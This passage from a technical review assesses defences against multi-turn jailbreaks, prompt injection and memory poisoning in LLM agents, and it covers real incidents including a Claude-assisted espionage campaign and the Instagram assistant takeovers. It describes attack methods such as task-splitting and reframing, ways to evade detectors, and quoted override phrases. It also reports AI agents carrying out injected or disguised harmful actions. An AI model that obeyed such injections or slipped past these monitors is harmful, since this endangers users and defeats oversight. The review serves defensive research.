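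DART was also much weaker when the agent chose an unsafe action on its own, without an outside instruction or a task split into steps. On Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of such cases, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models and near chance for the least capable.

### Gradients in real conversations

Sheta and colleagues tested a different internal signal, the gradient, which describes how changing each of a model's weights would affect the probability of a given output. Their detector builds on GradSafe, an earlier method for single requests. GradSafe pairs a user's message with the word "Sure" and calculates the gradient for this answer. It then compares the result with the average gradient for known harmful requests:

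$$S(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\ g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To score a whole conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of a chosen number of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

Sheta and colleagues' detector struggled with real users' chats, and it also got worse when it received more context. With those chats as the harmless examples, its AUROC for human-written jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.81 for single messages, 0.76 for runs of three and 0.74 for all the messages together. Even in conversations of seven or more user messages, scoring one message at a time worked better than scoring the full history. The researchers think harmless text dilutes the signal. But on Qwen2.5-7B the full history gave the best result, an AUROC of 0.59, so dilution can't be a general rule.

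Successful Crescendo attacks were harder to detect than human-written ones. The AUROC was 0.50 for single messages, no better than chance, and 0.31 for runs of three, where the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats. The attacker's messages were neutral and formal, while the harmful text appeared in the model's replies, which this detector does not read. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that successful Crescendo conversations looked harmless in the hidden states.

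Sheta and colleagues also tried removing the directions typical of harmless conversations, the step that helped DART so much. In a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations, this reduced the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.70. The results may differ because one method uses gradients and the other uses hidden states, or because the harmless examples were different. Sheta and colleagues used real chats, some of which contained role-play or jailbreak templates, so removing the directions typical of those chats could also remove part of the attack signal. DART's harmless sessions came from benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it on ordinary users' traffic, so an operator would have to measure its false-alarm rate again before relying on it.

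### Conversation geometry from outside the model

Companies that sell access to proprietary models don't normally give customers the hidden states or gradients. OpenAI could run a detector like DART on its own models, but a business that builds an agent on GPT-6 Astra can't. It could instead run the same transcript through an open-weight model and read that model's hidden states, but these would describe how a different model represents the conversation and might not match what happens inside the agent.

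Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, avoid the problem by using only text. They convert each message into a vector with a word-count method or a separate embedding model, then treat the conversation as a path through these vectors. They measure features of the path's shape, including its total length, the distance between its ends and how often it returns to earlier regions. They calculated these features for 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and trained simple classifiers to predict which attacks would succeed. Overall, 69.6% of the attacks succeeded.

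The AUROC was 0.99, but nearly all of this came from the number of turns. Failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit, whereas successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average, so a longer path almost always meant failure. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to 0.65–0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61.

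Judging by the published percentages, this comparison includes only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful attacks, because the rest succeeded before a sixth turn. The early-warning result therefore doesn't apply to the typical successful attack.

The experiment also contains no harmless conversations. It tests whether an attack's success can be predicted, while an operator needs to know whether a session is an attack. Llama Guard 4 scored at chance when it saw the first four turns, but this is only weak evidence about how well it detects attacks. Because every conversation was an attack, a filter that correctly flagged them all would also have an AUROC of 0.5.

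### Drift without an attacker

Agents and chatbots can drift from their instructions without anyone steering them. A detector has to tolerate this drift, or it will raise more and more false alarms in long sessions. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions agree exactly.

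The study used τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer dealing with a shop's or airline's agent. It measured drift in the simulated customer, not in the agent. For three open-weight models, the drift stayed within a fairly narrow range over the conversation. Reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence by 6–12%. A judge model's rating of how well the customer kept to its role and goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

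In a second task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage in formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. This is closer to gradual steering, although nothing harmful was at stake. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

*D*\* is the level at which the line predicts no further change. For Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4. With reminders, the level fell to 17.6. For Llama-3.1-70B, the level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, so they didn't help every model.

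Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values of *b* as a force that pulls the model back towards this level. But random variation around a fixed average would also give a *b* of about −1, because an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one. Without reminders, the measured values of *b* ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The results are good evidence that drift didn't keep growing over eight turns, but weak evidence of a restoring force. They also concern the model's output, so they don't show whether hidden states level off in the same way.

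Repeating the user's request also helped against objective drifting and memory poisoning in tests by Jiang and colleagues. The reminder contains none of the attacker's words, so a small model can't mistake them for a new command, as it apparently did when DART quoted them.

### Reading a signal and changing behaviour

A direction can predict an agent's behaviour without causing it, so Wang and colleagues tested whether DART's direction has any influence. They took 111 runs in which one of three Qwen models had carried out an injected instruction, went back to the moment before the action, intervened and let the model continue. An intervention succeeded if the harmful action disappeared and the agent still worked on the user's task.

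A one-line reminder succeeded in 52%, 47% and 20% of cases, depending on the model. Appending artificial tokens designed to push the hidden state along the direction succeeded at most 10% of the time, about as often as appending tokens designed for a random direction.

Changing the hidden state directly had a stronger effect, succeeding in 68% of cases at one of the middle layers of Qwen3-14B. Moving the state back to its normal value along the direction wasn't enough, and the researchers had to push it just as far past that value. They report no comparison with an equally strong push in a random direction, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from this particular direction.

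The same push worked only 2% to 4% of the time in the late layers, even though hostile and clean contexts were about eight times as far apart near the end of the model as in the middle. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's action is already determined by that point, so the signal is easy to detect but changing it no longer helps.

A detector can use a signal that only accompanies an attack, as long as attackers don't learn to attack without producing it. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model could fit a similar direction and reword his text until DART's total stayed below the threshold. Because that total depends only on the current hidden state, he could also try adding harmless-looking text that moves the state back before the final step. Wang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who adapts to the detector, and Sheta and colleagues explicitly exclude such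 attackers from their study.

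## Tests of detectors that follow the agent's actions

Detectors that follow an agent's actions are designed to catch an attack however it is worded. A thief who wants an agent to pay him can email it about a new bank account, send a corrected invoice or apologise for an earlier mistake. But the money has to reach an account he controls, so the payment looks much the same whatever he writes.

In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) found a similar constraint on attackers who plant false memories. If an agent looks up stored facts through visible tool calls, it has to call the memory tool before the email tool for the attack to succeed, however the false memory is worded. An agent that loads its memories automatically makes no memory call, so this sequence would not appear.

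Actions are less revealing when an honest user might want the same one, such as buying a $49.99 shirt.

### When every call is permitted

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has an agent find a strategy document, look up a business contact and email him the document. The agent may search files, search contacts and send email, but the document is confidential and the contact works for a potential competitor.

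A rule that checks only the last call would allow the leak, because the tool is permitted and the address is valid. Forbidding all email to outsiders would stop the leak, but would also block every emailed quote and invoice. A more precise rule would forbid sending confidential files to outsiders. Applying it requires the history as well as the call, because the system has to track where the attachment came from and keep it marked as confidential if the agent summarises or renames it.

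Operators can also write rules for whole sequences of actions. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues, a system called AgentTrust compares the session with seven predefined attack chains, so it can't recognise an attack that follows none of them.

Many operators instead use a trained guard, a model that reads the user's request, the history and the proposed tool call, then approves or blocks the call. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether such guards' decisions depend on the action or on how it is written. They used a program to rewrite tool calls from JSON, a structured data format, as Python code and as shell commands, which is how many coding agents act. The program checked that each version could be turned back into the original call, so the action stayed the same.

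These are the results for seven of the 11 guards on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe:

| Guard | Unsafe calls blocked (JSON) | Harmless calls blocked (JSON) | Increase in harmless calls blocked, shell (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 31% | 16% | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 100% | 63% | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 40% | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 88% | 8% | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 99% | 4% | +0.3 |
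| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 8% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 1% | 0.0 |

The first five are specialised guards for agents, and four of them blocked many more harmless calls when the same action appeared as a shell command. None of the five missed more attacks on these steps. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were built to judge plans or whole sessions, so their poor starting figures may be partly due to unfamiliar input.

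TS-Guard judges single steps. Its false-alarm rate rose from 7.8% with JSON calls to 29% with shell commands. If its mistakes are independent, a harmless job of five calls would finish without a block 67% of the time with JSON and 18% of the time with shell commands.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who work for the security firm Kontext, fixed the problem with about forty lines of code that translate each command back into JSON before it reaches the guard. The translation works only for commands as simple as those in the test. A script that an agent writes itself might contain loops and calculations, leaving no single tool call to translate it back into.

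Several guards also relied on the agent's written reasoning. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed it, the share of harmless AgentDojo calls that AgentDoG blocked rose by 11.9 points, while Claude's fell by 3.2 points. A steered agent may explain a harmful call in the attacker's terms, so the attack could also influence a guard that relies on the explanation.

### Marking where an attack entered

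DriftNet (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reads the log of a session and labels each step as harmless, as the point where an injection entered, as hijacked, or as containing an injection that the agent resisted. It also classifies the session as a whole.

For each step, the detector receives the tool's name, the agent's reasoning, the call's arguments and the result. A pretrained language model converts this text into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the email addresses and links in the agent's arguments, including whether they are outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A transformer with 1.8 million trainable parameters then compares all the steps with one another.

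In one training example, an agent looks up the fees for a loan. The result includes a false policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside address for checking, and the agent then adds that address as a beneficiary. The four extra numbers are still zero at the lookup and change at the next step, when the agent first uses the address.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested DriftNet on their own benchmark, *AgentDrift* (2026), which contains 12,536 artificial sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier that uses six features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords. Neither detector had seen the types of task in the test sessions:

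| Test sessions | Number | Flagged by simple classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys the attacker until the end | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Agent obeys after a delay | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent resists the attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless, but resembles an attack | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

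The simple classifier did well when many steps served the attacker, but missed most attacks with only one or two such steps. DriftNet caught nearly all attacks of both kinds and raised fewer false alarms. But if one session in 1,000 were a successful attack and the rest were ordinary, only about 6% of DriftNet's alarms would be real.

DriftNet marked exactly the right entry point in 98.7% of the attacks. To measure how well it found the hijacked steps, Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared the set it marked, *Ĥ*, with the correct set, *H*:

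$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{H} \cap H|}{|\hat{H} \cup H|}$$

If steps 4, 5 and 6 are hijacked and the detector marks 5, 6 and 7, two steps are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. DriftNet's average score was 0.979.

DriftNet missed 12 attacks. In 11 of them, the agent's harmful actions involved no outside recipient, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder. In nine, the text labelled as the injection contained no recognisable instruction, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain suspect mistakes in the generated data. But semantic pressure contains no instruction either, so DriftNet might miss that too.

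One language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all the sessions, and the verdicts can often be predicted from names alone. A lookup that uses only the session's fictional user and company gives the right verdict 86.9% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always giving the more common verdict. DriftNet can read the names in the text, so it may have partly learned this shortcut. The shortcut wouldn't help it find the right step within a session, so the step labels are better evidence than the overall verdicts.

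The sessions had only 3 to 11 steps, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector. DriftNet looks only for attacks that arrive through tool results, so it isn't designed to catch a hostile user. In these tests, it analyzed sessions after they had ended, so it could help an investigator but couldn't stop a payment.

### Tracing an action back to its cause

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks*, look for the cause of a harmful action. In their example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The page contains a hidden instruction to create a deploy token, a credential that gives access to the code, and send it to the attacker.

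For the honest task, data flows from the user's request to the issue page and back to the same page as a reaction. In the attack, text from the issue page makes the agent open the project's settings and create a token. The agent then sends the token out of GitLab to the attacker's server in a web request. A developer might ask for any of these actions, but here the user asked for none of them, and they all depend on text that someone else wrote.

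Their detector, CausalTrace, draws this as a graph. Its arrows record that one step used data from another, passed on trust or made a later step possible. The detector then asks whether the harm would still have happened if the injection had been blocked:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid do(\text{injection} = 0))$$

The *do* means removing the injection and keeping the rest of the system the same. In the GitLab case, without the injection, the agent would have added the reaction and stopped, so the probability is close to zero and the injection caused the harm. If the user had asked for a new token, the agent would have created one even without the injection. The detector also follows the arrows backwards from the harmful action and forwards from the injection to recover the whole chain.

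The abstract of *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* claims that CausalTrace detects attacks well and outperforms methods that scan content, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Without a false-alarm rate, an operator can't tell how often CausalTrace would interrupt legitimate work.

In some legitimate tasks, the agent's actions depend on outside text. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a web page, the agent would not run any of the guide's commands without the page. A shopping agent's choice depends on product reviews in the same way, whether the reviews are honest or paid for. The detector therefore also needs information about how much influence the user meant to allow. When the user is the attacker, the detector has nothing to remove, because the user's own request causes the harm.

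MELON tests what caused an action by running the agent again without the user's task. If the agent proposes the same action, the action probably came from a tool result. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that, with MELON, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 42.1% on Llama-3.3 and 20.7% on Qwen3. The researchers suspect that the latter two models follow MELON's instructions less reliably, which makes the comparison between runs inconsistent.

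*AttriGuard* (He and colleagues, 2026) instead weakens the influence of the tool results and checks whether the agent still makes the call. According to its abstract, no fixed attacks succeeded on four models, the agents lost little usefulness, and the defense continued to resist attackers who adapt. Kim, Wallis and colleagues (2026) similarly look for actions that the user's request no longer explains in *Causal Armor*. They argue that constantly cleaning all outside content makes agents slower and less useful even when nobody is attacking.

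### A separate record for long tasks

Shadow Memory, the defence by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, checks each action before the agent carries it out. One part, the memory manager, keeps a short record of the user's intent and anything suspicious. The other, a judge, reads the record and the proposed action, then approves or rejects it:

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad d_t = J(a_t, m_t)$$

Here *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the record at turn *t*, *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is what happened at the previous turn, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the proposed action and *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the decision. When the agent finds the strategy document, the manager records that the document is confidential. At the next turn, the manager records that the contact works elsewhere. The judge approves both searches but rejects the email.

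The judge and the manager both run on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which learned by trial and error. The judge receives a reward for each correct decision. The manager also receives part of the reward for later decisions, because a note may only become useful several turns later. With the setting used for attacks by users, the manager receives full credit for a correct decision in the current turn, 25% for one in the next turn and about 6% for one in the turn after that.

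The researchers attacked an agent running on GPT-5.1 with STAC's chains of innocent-looking tool calls:

| Defence | Attacks succeed | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – |
| Trained judge reading the full history | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Memory and judge, both untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Memory and judge, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% | 6,700 |
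| Memory and judge, both trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version stopped every attack by rejecting everything, so its 0% attack success rate doesn't show that it can detect attacks. The trained version did better with the short record than with the full history, and used about half as many tokens.

The test was very small. All the attack success rates are multiples of 1/24, so 8.3% probably means 2 of 24 attacks succeeded. The true rate could then be from about 1% to 27%, and the difference from the judge that read the full history would be only two attacks.

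Wang, Jiang and colleagues then gave the attacker more information. An attacker who knew the design and the instructions to both parts succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. When a much stronger model revised the attacker's messages, access to the reasons for each rejection raised this to 16.7%, and access to the record as well raised it to 25.0%. With the original attacking model, the extra information made no difference. In the successful case they describe, the attacker gave an innocent explanation of a kind that honest users often give, and nothing in the session could confirm or contradict it.

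Shadow Memory did better when the attacker was someone other than the user. On banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, AgentLAB's task injection never succeeded against any of three agents, even when the attacker could read the record. In these tasks, the judge can compare each action with the user's own request. Shadow Memory's developers, who include AgentLAB's four authors, left objective drifting and memory poisoning for future work.

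With the defence, the agents completed nearly as many harmless tasks as without it. The percentages match whole numbers out of 37, so GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3 probably each completed one fewer task, and Qwen3 the same number.

### Changing how the agent chooses its next action

Before an agent faces an attacker, ToolShield generates risky test cases for each tool, runs them and turns the results into safety lessons for the agent to use later. For example, an agent that deleted a folder in a test and couldn't restore it might learn to check for a backup before deleting. The model doesn't need retraining, but ToolShield has to explore every new tool.

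Dai and colleagues developed a different method, ReDiR, which generates each action with a compressed summary of the risks so far. In their example, a user asks for a function that returns one half of a destructive command, then for a function that returns the other half. The user's last message asks the agent to run the two together, but contains neither half of the command itself.

They train ReDiR in three steps:

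1. They split harmful tasks over several turns and record each session up to the last message.
2. They give the same model the whole task in one plain request, which makes the harm easier to recognise, and keep the responses that safely end the session.
3. They train an addition to the model that compresses the split session into eight vectors. These vectors should make the original model end the split session as it ended the plain one.

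The system recalculates the vectors before every action and adds them to the model's input, where the user never sees them. Training on harmless sessions discourages changes to the agent's normal behaviour. Like DART, the method requires access to the model's internals.

Dai and colleagues compared both defences on MT-AgentRisk, where the user is the attacker. They also tested MAGE, another defence that keeps a shadow memory:

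| Agent's model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2% | 54.7% | 29.4% | 5.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.2% | 31.5% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8% | 50.7% | 34.2% | 7.9% |

All three defences were trained on the same 55 file-system tasks. The published rates seem to cover all 365 benchmark tasks, including those 55. This overlap can't explain ReDiR's lead, because attacks also succeeded less than 7% of the time with the eight groups of tools it wasn't trained on.

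The comparison put ToolShield at a disadvantage. ToolShield is meant to explore the tools it will protect, but here its lessons came only from the file system, while most of the tasks used other tools. It also performed worse than DART in the test by Wang and colleagues, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

ReDiR was much less effective against attacks through tool results. On AgentDojo it reduced the attack success rate from 20.7% to 13.1% on Qwen, while MAGE reduced it to 1.2%. But the agent completed 69.1% of its harmless tasks with MAGE, compared with 83.5% without a defence and 88.7% with ReDiR. An operator worried mainly about hostile users might therefore choose a different defence from an operator whose agents read a lot of outside text.

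### Limiting what the agent can do

An operator can also assume that somebody will steer the agent, and restrict its permissions to limit the damage. An agent that may only read issues and add reactions can't create a deploy token, no matter how the hidden text is worded. This approach needs no detection threshold.

Other defences limit what outside content can influence. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite CaMeL, which separates control flow from data flow, and IPIGuard, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted content. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the plan has steps for reading the page and writing the summary. Text on the page can affect the summary, but it can't add a step that invites a stranger to the company's Slack.

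A fixed plan doesn't protect against false data within a permitted step. If the plan is to pay the account named in the supplier's email, and that account belongs to a thief, the agent will pay the thief. The company could prevent this by allowing payments only to accounts in its own records. A fixed plan also doesn't stop paid reviews from influencing a shopping agent, but a program that filters shirts by size and picks the cheapest would ignore them.

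These limits make an agent less useful when it has to learn what to do as it goes. An agent repairing a program can't plan every step before reading the error message, and one asked to deal with emails has to act on what they contain. An operator can ask the user to approve each change of plan, but people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that IPIGuard lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 62.2% to 56.8% on GPT-4o-mini, from 75.7% to 73.0% on Llama-3.3 and from 86.5% to 78.4% on Qwen3. With IPIGuard, the attack success rate averaged over five attacks was about 1% on each model. They consider the loss of completed tasks significant, but if there were 37 tasks, it amounts to two, one and three tasks. They describe IPIGuard as a model that cleans tool results rather than one that fixes a plan, so fixing the plan may not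 account for the whole loss. The loss would probably be larger for open-ended work, because banking and Slack tasks are fairly predictable.

Separating trusted from untrusted text helps less when the user is the adversary, because the user's messages are the trusted instructions. The man who wants to destroy the patent application doesn't need an outside document, and the plan would include each of his requests.

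Restricting privileges can still help if the agent has more access than its user. Dai and colleagues consider this case, in which a user reaches a company's files and databases only through the agent. If the agent checks the user's permissions before each call, the user can't open files through it that he couldn't open himself. But the check doesn't stop a sales manager from exporting the customer list if he has permission to, so the company might also require a second person to approve the export. For deletions, keeping a recoverable copy for a month is easier.

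### Recovering from an attack

When an operator discovers an attack, he can return the conversation to an earlier point and let the agent continue from there. This removes the later messages from its context, but a payment stays paid and a deleted file stays deleted. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, therefore distinguish three cases:

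| What happened | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| The agent made a one-off mistake and only read data | Go back to an earlier point and continue |
| The agent only read data, but the hostile text is still there | Go back, and warn the agent about the text |
| The agent changed something | Repair each change as well, or call a person if one can't be undone |

The system needs a separate detector to supply the step where the trouble probably began. It works backwards from that step, asking a small language model whether each step served the user's task. For steps that didn't, it lists the changes the agent made, looks up the documentation of the applications involved and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible ones. It stops after several harmless steps in a row.

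The current version goes back only if the agent made no changes, and otherwise sends a report to a person. It doesn't repair anything. According to the abstract, the method "generally" makes correct recovery decisions on AppWorld, a benchmark of long tasks across many applications.

A backward search that stops after several harmless steps could miss the source of a delayed attack like those in DriftNet's test. Suppose an agent reads hostile text at step 3, continues its normal work and obeys the text at step 9. Working backwards from step 9, the system finds steps 8, 7 and 6 harmless and stops. If it then returns the agent to step 8, the hostile text is still in the context and the agent may obey it again. Recovery therefore requires finding where the text entered, which DriftNet tries to mark, as well as where the harm began.

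Sorting operations into reads and changes can also be misleading. Fetching a web page normally counts as a read, but the page's address can carry stolen data to the attacker's server. In the Slack demonstration, the attacker has the agent invite the stranger to the workspace and then remove him. This restores the member list, but the stranger may have already copied the channel's messages. In the GitLab case, the operator can cancel the deploy token, but someone still has to find out whether the attacker used it first.

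## Reports from deployed systems

The best-documented case of task splitting and reframing outside the laboratory is a 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

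### The espionage campaign

GTG-1002 built a program that divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The program tracked the attack's progress and combined the results from many sessions.

The attackers also reframed the work by claiming to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with a defensive test. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Splitting the work into steps would probably not have been enough, because some steps look harmful even in isolation. In one database theft, Claude extracted password hashes and created a hidden account for later access. Requests to do these things look acceptable only if the database's owner has agreed to a test.

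Anthropic's account is unclear about how much of the attack Claude could see. Anthropic says that Claude carried out the tasks without access to the broader malicious context, but also that Claude kept its context over several days and documented the whole attack. Both may be true of different instances of Claude. Where Claude did see the whole attack, the cover story must have mattered more than splitting it into separate tasks.

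Anthropic published none of the conversations and didn't report how often Claude refused, so it is unclear whether the cover story worked at the first message or only after a long exchange. The case is good evidence that real attackers use decomposition and reframing, but weak evidence that they escalate gradually.

According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" gave the attackers away. A genuine security tester might send any one of the same requests, but would be unlikely to probe government agencies and companies in several countries at once, at several operations per second. Anthropic doesn't say which signal led it to detect the attack. The campaign was already under way when it was detected, and Anthropic took another ten days to map its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

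### Later cases from the same operator

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of them, the attackers' requests or conversations hid the purpose of the work, or the attackers got past a refusal:

| Group | Purpose | What Claude was given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-30006 (Iran) | Malware and phishing pages | Harmless-looking web-development requests | Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but safeguards were less consistent when the work was split |
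| GTG-87001 (Yemen) | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Pieces of work in separate sessions, none showing the full intent | Safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
| GTG-27006 (Russia) | Buying goods despite European export controls | Requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches | Each request seemed mundane |
| GTG-14021 (China) | Suppressing dissent | A new prompt after a refusal | Claude named ten private citizens to target |
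| GTG-15001 (China) | Dating apps with fake users | What looked like an ordinary role-play app | Claude stayed in character in nearly all sampled exchanges |

GTG-30006 comes closest to the laboratory comparisons of whole and divided tasks, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, and the two sets of requests weren't matched. A request for a login page is less harmful by itself than a request for malware, so Claude would refuse it less often even without any attempt at deception.

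The GTG-14021 case may show only that a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's private reasoning made far more attempts, sending over 12,000 test requests that each used a different technique. Most failed, but the lab reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign. An attacker who can make that many attempts may not need a long, gradual conversation.

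The dating apps are a real example of the problem of identical transcripts. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 artificial personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed the service was fully human. Anthropic writes that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any exchange. An honest companion app could produce much the same conversations, so a detector would also need to know what the company had told its customers.

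### Which sessions belong together

Detecting a task split over several sessions requires knowing which sessions come from the same person. Accounts are an unreliable way to tell. Anthropic found one account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Combining that account's sessions would mix different customers' work.

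Operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. It is therefore realistic to assume, as Sun and colleagues do, that an attacker can spread requests over accounts that the service can't connect, at least if the attacker is well funded.

An attacker can also divide work between companies. One platform for life-science researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so neither company would see all of the work. The platform also reached Claude through a service that retained no data, which left less for an investigator to read. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires data retention and information about the customer's account and institution. These measures would help a detector follow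 a long task, but they would also mean keeping more of honest customers' confidential work.

A filter that reads single requests can still contribute to such an investigation. In this case, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked one request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Staff traced the request and discovered the platform, which served dozens of researchers. They then began examining the other requests.

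### The Instagram takeovers

Describing the STING experiments, Petersen writes that Meta "admitted" in June 2026 that attackers had used social engineering to trick its AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. But in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta writes that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate part of the code. The system didn't check whether the email address in a reset request belonged to the account, so it sent password-reset links to attackers.

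Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker demonstrates the method. He connects from an internet address near the victim's home town, requests a password reset and opens a chat with the assistant. He asks it to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sends a code to that address. According to Global News, he can choose a new password after he enters the code in the chat.

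The attacker in the video simply asks, as Willison (2026) points out, and doesn't wear down any resistance. Willison thinks the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. A user who had lost access to an old email account might make the same request, so a detector that reads the conversation would have little evidence of an attack. Comparing the new address with the one on file would have exposed the mismatch. A second login factor would probably also have helped, since the hackers said the method failed against accounts with one.

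The number of victims is uncertain. Meta told Maine's attorney general that the incident had potentially affected 20,225 people. According to SecurityWeek, that count may include some legitimate owners who had reset their own passwords. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure.

Gizmodo reports that, according to the Maine filing, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. Word of the method was spreading on Telegram that day, and hackers defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account that weekend. Meta's letter doesn't explain how the company noticed the breach, but the dates suggest that publicity may have played a larger part than monitoring.

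### Injections on live websites

There is more public evidence of attacks through web pages, but these attacks look nothing like gradual steering. In April 2026, the security firm Forcepoint published ten cases of hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on live websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes one that specifies a $5,000 PayPal payment and another meant to make a coding agent delete files. Several others are trivial, such as an instruction to write a poem about corn and another to credit a blogger and repeat the word "cows".

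Sewani concludes that attackers are using such injections, and that shared templates suggest organised tooling. But none of the examples includes an agent that obeyed or a person who lost money. Some may be jokes or protests by the sites' owners. One is in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani interprets the label as camouflage, but it may be accurate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the examples as fairly innocuous.

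Forcepoint searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "if you are an LLM". Sewani acknowledges that the same phrases appear in articles by people trying to stop these attacks, so somebody has to check the context of each match. More seriously, the search can miss gradual attacks, which needn't contain any of these phrases. It would have missed the durability claim in AgentLAB's shopping demonstration, for example.

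Suppose that 1% of gradual attacks happen to contain one of the phrases, and that the searched pages include 100 such attacks. If the attacks are independent, the probability that the search finds none of them is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The search could therefore easily find no gradual attacks even if the collection contained 100 of them. It can show that blunt injections exist, but it provides very little evidence of how rare gradual ones are.

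Google searched a much larger collection, with two to three billion crawled pages a month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google focused on static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections, and left out social media. Public web pages also don't include private emails, company documents or agents' stored memories, where an attacker could plant text for one victim. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* likewise reports injections observed on the web.

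Gradual attacks may be rare because simpler ones often work. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who inserted malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained its access keys for several AI services. The criminal then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that these attacks relied on slow persuasion.

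### Demonstrations and an anecdote

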